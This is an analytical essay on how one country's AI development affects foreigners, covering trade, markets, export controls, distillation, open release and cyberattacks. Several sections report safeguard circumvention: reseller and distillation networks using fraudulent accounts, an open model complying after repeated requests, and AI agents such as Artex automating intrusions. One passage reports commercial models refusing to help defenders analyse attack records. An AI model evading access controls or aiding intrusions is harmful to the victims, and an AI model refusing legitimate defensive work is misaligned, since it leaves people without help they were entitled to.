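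The economist Furman, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, assumed that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, with a share of about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction. He thinks the overall share could be higher, and recent trade figures support him. In the third quarter, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI-related investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Because so much of the equipment is imported, one of the largest investment booms in American history had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%.

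AI spending often benefits workers and shareholders in Asia first, and they would be among the first to suffer if it stopped. Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects a pullback to slow American growth without causing a recession, and thinks Taiwan and South Korea are more likely to be affected, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

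### If AI shares fall

Many foreigners own part of the boom through index funds, without having thought much about it. American companies make up about 64% of a widely used index of world shares, according to Fortune (2026). When a Dutch saver puts €100 into a pension fund that tracks the index, about €64 goes into American shares, much of it into those of a few technology companies.

Foreigners hold about $41 trillion of American shares, equal to 44% of the rest of the world's GDP, according to Gopinath's *The Third Wave* (2026). The proportion was about 20% before the 2008 financial crisis. If the American stock market fell by 20%, foreign holders would lose about $8 trillion on paper, or 9% of annual GDP outside the United States. A fall confined to AI companies would cost them less.

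The loss of output would be much smaller than the loss of wealth. In one IMF scenario, a retreat from AI investment lowers world GDP by up to 0.4% by 2028, and consumption by up to 0.6%, according to *IMF答一财* (葛, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The IMF thinks the richer Asian stock markets could fall furthest, because their shares move most closely with AI shares. European markets follow AI shares less closely, but investors there may still lose money on the American shares they have bought since 2022.

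Companies in the industry also depend on each other's money. A chip maker may invest in an AI company, which promises to spend the money on chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviewed 14 such arrangements. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

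Shareholders accept the risk that prices will fall, so foreign investors can't complain to the United States merely because their shares in an AI company lose value. If falling share prices led to a slump, people who own no shares could lose their jobs. They never accepted that risk, but their loss would still be a price effect because it would come through falling demand.

The shareholders' consent does depend on honest information. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that these circular arrangements make it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI. That is not evidence of fraud. But if a company hid such arrangements and its government knowingly let it, foreign shareholders would have a much stronger complaint, because Mill's test requires consent to be undeceived as well as free.

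### Subsidies and export controls

Governments also shift costs abroad knowingly, if not deliberately. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) gives examples such as reserving subsidised computing for domestic firms and restricting exports of advanced chips. The economist Joan Robinson used the phrase "beggar thy neighbour" in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Aaronson suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, personal data and capital may fit this description.

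Subsidies are the milder case. Saudi Arabia announced $40 billion for AI investment in 2024, and Aaronson points out that most countries can't match such sums. A start-up in Nairobi may lose engineers to a subsidised rival and pay more for its chips, but it may also get a cheaper model to build on, paid for by foreign taxpayers. These are price effects, and a country may subsidise its own industry unless it has agreed not to. Many countries have agreed in trade deals not to discriminate against each other's firms. Aaronson argues that some AI policies could break those rules, although the agreements allow exceptions for purposes such as national security.

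The economist Dani Rodrik reserves Robinson's phrase "beggar-my-neighbour" for policies that benefit a country only because they harm others. Research grants don't fit this definition, because they would be worth having even if no foreigner lost by them. An export ban meant to slow a rival does fit, because it costs the exporter sales and helps the exporter only by holding the rival back. Whether the rival is dangerous enough to justify the ban is a separate question about races between states.

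China has no more right to buy American chips than Filipino call centres have to handle American phone calls. But the United States also forbids foreign factories from using American tools or designs to make certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. The law, rather than prices, then stops a Taiwanese factory from selling these chips to a Chinese customer. The United States can reply that a country may set conditions on the use of tools made there. This is a reasonable answer to the Taiwanese factory, at least for tools it bought after the rule existed, but the Chinese customer never agreed to any conditions.

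### When the effects begin

| Effect | Who bears it | Kind of effect | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, land use, and most strain on water and the grid | People nearby | Local | Research and training, as building starts |
| Shortage in a shared river, or a blackout on a shared grid | People just over the border | Direct | Research and training |
| Carbon dioxide | Everyone, mostly abroad | Direct | Research and training |
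| Dearer memory and power equipment | Buyers worldwide | Price | Before training, with the first large orders |
| Fall in AI shares | Investors and suppliers worldwide | Price | Any stage, even before there is a product |
| Subsidies | Rival firms abroad | Mostly price | Usually research and training |
| Export controls on other countries' trade | Foreign sellers and buyers | Direct | When the government issues the rule |

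Keeping Heron secret would not prevent any of these effects. Its developer may order memory chips a year before training starts, and investors can bid up the company's shares on a rumour.

Electricity use and emissions keep growing after training, as customers use the model. Answering a simple question now takes very little electricity, but generating video or carrying out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more, according to the IEA. When the company sells Heron abroad from its own data centres, foreign customers' use produces emissions at home. If the company releases the weights openly, the emissions occur wherever people run their copies, so a German firm that downloads them uses German electricity, generated under German rules.

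## How AI capabilities spread to other countries

A German firm that downloads the weights of Heron, the imagined model, has the whole model. But foreign laboratories can gain much of Heron's capability without the weights, by reading the company's research, hiring its staff, training on Heron's answers, or just learning that such a model exists and working out how to build their own.

A capability that spreads can cause harm in countries its first developer never dealt with, as when criminals on another continent get a tool for finding software flaws. How much this harm weakens the first country's claim to decide alone depends on whether that country could have kept the capability at home and whether others would soon have had it anyway.

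### Research, people and rediscovery

When a laboratory publishes a method, foreign competitors can read about it the same day. In 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error with less computing power, and laboratories in other countries now use versions of it.

A paper explains a method, but its readers still need chips, data and many failed attempts to make it work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If papers contained everything these companies needed, they could skip most of the experiments.

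A company can prevent its methods from spreading through published research by keeping them secret, and the leading companies publish much less than they used to. A government would find it harder to stop this spread, because thousands of university researchers work on AI and rely on reading each other's results.

People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed, and can use it from their first day. This movement probably favours the United States now. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

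An employer can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they still take what they know with them. A government could stop its AI researchers from emigrating, but Mill thought outsiders should leave a community alone only if it lets dissatisfied members go.

A laboratory can also learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because after Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes, other runners soon did too. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes very accurately. Within about seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's design built a similar program. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

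OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its announcement, several other laboratories had their own, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

A country could prevent others from rediscovering an AI capability only by hiding that the capability exists. A government might manage that for a military model, at least for a while, but a company cannot sell a product without letting people know it exists.

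### Access to the product

Foreign customers can use Heron's abilities as soon as they open an account. They don't learn how to build a model, and they lose access if the company closes the account.

A model sold only in its home country can have users abroad within days. Companies can refuse foreign customers, but resellers get around this by buying access under false names and passing it on. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

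### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also use the answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. Suppose a foreign laboratory sends Heron 100,000 programming problems and saves the worked solutions. The laboratory runs the code, throws out the solutions that fail, and trains its own model to produce the rest. That model gains some of Heron's skill.

DeepSeek has shown how well this can work with its own reasoning model, R1. It used about 800,000 of R1's answers to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The largest of the smaller models solved 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

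In February 2026, three American companies reported that others were distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, despite the ban on customers in China.

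MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic identified the laboratories from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

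The American government then made the same accusation. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign companies in a memo and suggested that models built this way might not keep up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation jointly in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and asserted that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

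A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that she had not read the specific reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

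The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models' answers. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to do this. The technique may be neutral, but Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of Claude, and the thousands of accounts it described were fraudulent, opened under false names.

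It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, considered Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. They amount to less than a fifth of the answers DeepSeek took from R1 to train its smaller models. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), enough to improve their models meaningfully. He still did not consider distillation crucial, because the best models also need a lot of trial-and-error training on their own attempts, which answers from other models cannot replace.

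In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an AI blogger calls distillation useful but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the ability to distill would be a temporary setback, mostly for the independent laboratories. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs several times over, but the laboratories it compares have only about a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

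The advisory also makes some odd claims. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, though it updated R1 in May. The models that the agencies say Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released under a permissive licence. They also claimed that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert had argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect on K3.

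These problems do not show that the companies are innocent. Three American developers reported similar behaviour, and Anthropic described it in detail, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours restricting their access to chips. Several Chinese laboratories probably distilled American models on a large scale and benefited from it, but the evidence does not show that their progress depended mainly on distillation.

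American companies can make distillation harder by checking identities, sharing information about suspicious accounts and hiding a model's reasoning. The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could give innocent customers worse answers. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while a model is sold to the public. A developer could sell only to a few customers it knows well, or keep the model for itself, but it would lose most of its revenue.

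### How far behind other countries are

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it works out how much earlier the best American model had reached about the same score as the best Chinese model to date. The longest gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

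In May 2026, Epoch AI made a similar comparison between open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. From January to May, open models were an average of four months behind. This counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one when the closed model's score is no longer significantly better, allowing for error in the scores. If the open model must score higher, the average is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

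Both of Epoch AI's figures for open models may be too low. Open models tend to do relatively worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Companies also withhold some of their best closed models, so Epoch AI can't score them.

The delay varies between skills. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of open and closed models. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

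In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A few months can still make a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

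A short delay also doesn't show that the follower copied. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek might have trained R1 on o1's answers, but it had published GRPO, the training method behind R1, several months before o1. It could already have been close to building a reasoning model and learned from OpenAI only that the approach worked. Laboratories that read the same papers and buy similar chips will often develop similar capabilities within months of each other.

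Better evidence of copying comes from account records and the models' behaviour. Lambert notes that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude, which he attributes to training on Claude's answers. But a model can also learn such phrases from chatbot conversations that people post online.

### Why open release is permanent

Open release lets people in other countries download the model itself. Suppose Heron's developer posts the weights, discovers a dangerous ability a few hours later and takes them down. Anyone who has already downloaded them still has a working copy and can give it to others.

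If the developer had only sold access to Heron, it could have withdrawn the model that afternoon. AISI and the *International AI Safety Report* both warn that a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but users with the weights can often undo it easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

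Governments can't undo the release of a model. China requires companies that run public AI services at home to pass security assessments, but those rules give it no power over copies abroad. American controls on chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Running a model requires suitable hardware as well as its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after the model went on sale, and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A hospital or a petty criminal is unlikely to own that many, though a cloud company may rent them out. Smaller models with similar capabilities soon follow. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models.

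A permanent release doesn't always do permanent harm. The extra danger lasts until attackers could have got something as good elsewhere, or defenders have adapted. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version, because it worried about misuse. Millions of people now have access to far better models, so GPT-2 makes little difference to anyone.

### Theft of the weights

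A thief who copies Heron's weights gets the same model as someone who downloads them after an open release, but sooner. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in a little over six hours.

Few leaks or thefts of AI technology are publicly known. Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, but the files in that case were mainly about Google's chips and data centres. A thief who got the weights of a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

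Companies can limit how many people can access the weights and how fast data can leave their computers. These measures make it harder for an employee or a criminal gang to steal the weights, but they may not stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a dangerous model, usually justified as a way to gain time, delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the model or use a rival one, while a small hospital's security team may have none of these options. Withholding the model could therefore delay the hospital more than the intelligence service.

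The model's central equation gives the amount that releasing an AI system adds to a group's expected capability at a later date:

capability added = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the system is to the group, t is the number of years elapsed, and λ is the rate at which the group finds an adequate substitute. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so a release adds little for a group that would probably have found one by then.

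In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait about 1.43 years. If the system is equally useful to both, with q equal to 1, then after one year attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. The release therefore adds 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'.

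Casual criminals, who would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, gain almost the full 1. Releasing the system in this example helps defenders more than spies, but it helps casual criminals most. Whether the release is a good idea depends on how much harm the criminals do and how well the defenders use what they get. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, say at rates of 1.5 and 0.2, the release adds nearly four times as much for the attackers as for the defenders.

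Commey also compared four policies: keeping control of the system, giving it to selected defenders first and everyone later, releasing it openly with safeguards, and releasing it with almost none. Each was best under some assumptions. Keeping control was best in 8% to 32% of the cases tried, depending on how wide a range of assumptions Commey allowed. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how long each group has to wait, so the model can't show which policy is right for Heron. A government would need to know those waiting times before claiming that secrecy gives it more time.

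A July 2026 attack shows why defenders might need open models. An AI agent broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Commercial models refused to help the company analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems built to stop one attack can prevent millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

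A government could easily divide Commey's groups by country, although the groups themselves do not correspond to countries. American officials might give Heron to American hospitals before Kenyan ones. The Kenyan hospitals have no general right to an American product, but their complaint would be stronger if criminals were attacking them with a stolen copy of Heron, because its developer would then have both helped create the danger and withheld the protection.

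### Who uses Chinese open models

Scientific articles provide some of the best evidence of how widely Chinese models have spread, because scientists usually name the models they use. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used language models in the research itself. The articles that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one family over the others.

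OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% of these single-family papers in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models also reached 44%, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22%. The share of Western open models declined, with Meta's Llama falling from 12% in 2025 to under 9%.

Much of this growth happened inside China. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin found that 37% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. So Chinese models have gained a following among foreign scientists, but they are far from the usual choice.

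The evidence on American business is less systematic. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service assistant because the model was good, fast and cheap. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter usage represents the whole market poorly, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

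Sequoia Capital, a technology investor, reports that Western companies are building products on Chinese open models and training new models on their answers. If the accusations about distillation are right, some American capabilities have returned to the United States this way. A Chinese laboratory takes them from Claude without permission and releases them in an open model, and an American company then legally trains on that model's answers.

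### Benefits and risks for poorer countries

People in poorer countries may gain the most from open models. One simulated attack in AISI's tests cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable. Prices for ordinary work differ less, but the difference can still determine whether a clinic in Malawi can afford an AI assistant. If the clinic runs an open model on its own machines, patients' records can stay there, and no foreign government can cut off the service.

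The same clinic may be poorly protected against cyberattacks. If it runs old software and has nobody to update it, a cheap tool for finding flaws helps criminals more than it helps the clinic. A richer hospital can hire people to use the tool defensively, so giving both the same model does not protect them equally. The benefits and risks of open release can therefore both be unusually large in poorer countries.

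The balance of benefits and risks from open release depends on what the model can do. The case for open release is strong for translation, teaching and medical advice, because the risk of misuse seems small compared with the benefits to people who have few other sources of help. The case is much weaker for hacking abilities well beyond what is already freely available, because defenders in poor countries will often be the last to use them. Developers may be able to separate these abilities to some extent, but Moonshot's attempt to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a small effect.

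Poorer countries could reasonably disagree with each other about this. A country with many doctors and weak computer security might prefer caution, while one with few doctors might accept the risk. Companies in the United States and China currently make the decision for both.

### Which routes a country can close

| Route | When it opens | How far a country can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Research and training | Largely, for a company's secret methods; hardly at all for academic work |
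| People who change jobs | Research and training | Hardly at all in a free country |
| Theft of weights | Research and training, once there are weights to steal | Partly, depending on security |
| Rediscovery | When outsiders learn of the result, often at sale | Only by keeping the result secret |
| Access to the product | Sale abroad, or sale at home through resellers | Partly |
| Distillation | Sale at home | Partly, unless the developer sells to very few customers |
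| Open release | Open release | Completely beforehand, not at all afterwards |

A country has the most control over open release. Its government can prevent harm from strangers who download Heron by blocking the release, so foreigners have good reason to object if it allows a dangerous one. They have less reason to object to the sale of Heron at home if the developer takes reasonable precautions, even though resellers and distillers may spread its abilities abroad. If Heron were dangerous enough, reasonable precautions might mean not selling it to the public at all.

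Once people know about Heron, rediscovery is not contained within one country, but it is a poor reason for foreigners to object. The foreign laboratory decides for itself to build the model and does most of the work. If a country were responsible for everyone who did something after it showed that it was possible, it would have to ask other countries before announcing any invention.

A country that keeps its best models at home can usually delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it, because developers elsewhere will rediscover it. The delay still matters. If releasing Heron gives criminals a tool six months earlier, its developer bears some responsibility for the harm they do in those six months, and less for what they do later. Developers in two countries could each excuse a release by arguing that the other would soon have released something similar, even though criminals would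 have to wait longer if both held back.

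## Cyberattacks, influence campaigns and military use

When one country's AI harms people in another, someone has usually chosen to use it that way, and the strength of the victims' complaint against the first country's government depends partly on who made that choice. A government that attacks a foreign hospital wrongs the patients directly, but if a criminal attacks the hospital with software from that country, the government is at most at fault for failing to prevent it.

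### States and private attackers

In December 2026, American officials said that hackers affiliated with China were most likely behind recent intrusions into CIA and FBI computers, according to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026). If Beijing ordered the intrusions, it can't call them its own affair, because their purpose was to affect another country. It could reasonably reply that the United States spies on China too, but that defends the intrusions as normal behaviour between rivals and doesn't make them a domestic matter.

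Attacks by private individuals and groups are harder to assign to a country. In August 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer posted a program called Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub. Artex can direct almost any language model through the steps of breaking into a computer system. Companies use such programs to test their own defences, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals and states soon used Artex against government agencies and businesses around the world. The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and eventually took it down.

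Suppose a gang in Europe runs Artex on an American model and robs a South Korean bank. A government may still be responsible under international law, even though none ordered the robbery. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters struck two British warships. The court didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states.

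By that standard, the European government is at fault if it knew about the gang and left it alone. China and the United States did not host the gang, so any fault of theirs lies in letting the program or the model get out. How serious that fault is depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable effort.

All of this assumes that someone can trace the attack. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the people responsible when it warned on 5 December about AI-assisted attacks worldwide. The difficulty of tracing attacks helps governments that secretly employ criminals, because they can claim they merely failed to stop them.

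### Why software makes security a shared matter

A hospital in Leeds and a bank in Lagos probably run some of the same software. If an AI model finds a flaw in it, the discovery affects the security of both, wherever the search took place.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much harm a stolen hacking tool can do outside the country that built it. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, had built a tool to exploit a flaw it found in Microsoft Windows. Somebody stole the tool and published it. Attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea then used it in a program that spread around the world, forcing English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

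AI makes software flaws much faster to find. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that programmers had fixed more than a thousand in one month in the core of Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on.

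Suppose the developer of Heron, the imagined model, uses it to search Linux for flaws before selling it to anyone. Heron begins to affect foreigners at the internal-use stage, as soon as it finds one. If the developer reports the flaw, Linux users everywhere become safer once they install the fix. If it sells the finding to an intelligence agency instead, users remain exposed without knowing it. An export ban on Heron wouldn't prevent this, because only knowledge of the flaw has to cross the border.

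### A flaw in WeChat

In September 2026, Calif, a small security firm in California, announced that it had used AI to find a serious flaw in WeChat, the app that nearly everyone in China uses. An attacker could have used the flaw to take over one account after another. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) estimates that over a billion phones or accounts were at risk. The firm took about two days to find the flaw and write a first working attack, and another week to build a demonstration that spread between its own phones. Calif thinks the work would once have taken a larger team months.

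Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, about the flaw on 24 July, a day after its engineers learned of it. Calif then lost access to its WeChat accounts for several days. By 28 August, Tencent had blocked the attack at its servers, which protected all users without requiring them to install anything. There was no sign that anyone had misused the flaw, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026).

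The flaw was already in WeChat, and somebody less scrupulous might have found it first, so the American firm's work left Chinese users safer. But it also put them at risk without asking them. Calif finished its demonstration on 11 August, more than two weeks before it could confirm that all users were safe. During that time, the safety of WeChat users in China depended on how well a small Californian firm guarded its computers. Calif itself warns that a single laboratory accident could release something of this kind.

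Calif could have waited for the fix before completing the demonstration, but software companies sometimes doubt a report until they see proof. Tencent did not confirm how serious the flaw was until September, the day after Calif sent it the working attacks.

Calif concludes that AI favours defenders, because there are more good people than bad and they can now fix flaws quickly. But WeChat was an unusually easy case, because one company runs the service and could protect everyone at once. A hospital may have an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer exists, so knowing about its flaws mostly helps attackers. The number of good people matters less than how quickly they can repair such machines.

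Chinese officials seem to have taken note of the case. About a week later, the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could endanger national security, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both powers were becoming more realistic about the risks, but that China feared "security" might become a pretext for restricting its technology. In *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*, Capelouto (2026) quotes the China expert Samm Sacks as saying that cyber vulnerabilities "don’t map neatly onto state borders".

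### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most people who use AI to find flaws are probably not as careful as Calif. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of them, an intrusion at the European Commission, reportedly involved Artex.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate had risen about fivefold. The leaks since April had affected a cumulative 260 million people, a total twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

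In South Korea, attackers using Artex stole data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to an FBI alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI also said that some attackers using the program had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It said the program lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once.

It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI. The Japanese figures include every kind of unauthorised access, although Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI tools powered many of the attacks. The NCSC's account is better evidence because its staff deal with the incidents, but the NCSC published no count. A real increase is likely because two government agencies and a surge of breaches all suggest one, but its size is unknown.

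According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought basic security practices could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Not installing an update isn't consent to a break-in, so a developer country shouldn't blame victims for leaving their systems out of date. That criticism is fairer when aimed at a government that neglects its own systems and then asks others to stop developing AI.

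### Tests on simulated networks

The strongest models can also find unfamiliar ways into a network. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The typical attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

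Progress has been very fast. In AISI's April tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the model. Tests on real products suggest that models have improved a lot but still fail against difficult targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

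These abilities probably had little to do with the autumn attacks, which the NCSC blamed on cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. But open models may soon have similar abilities. In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, anyone with suitable hardware could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but without its safeguards, by the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps.

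Defenders can use the same models to test their own networks, and $168 is little compared with the cost of a break-in. Defenders then need people to fix the flaws they find. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### Discoveries about encryption

An AI discovery can force people abroad to act even if nobody attacks them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. This type of encryption relies on mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because quantum computers, once powerful enough, could break much of the encryption in use today.

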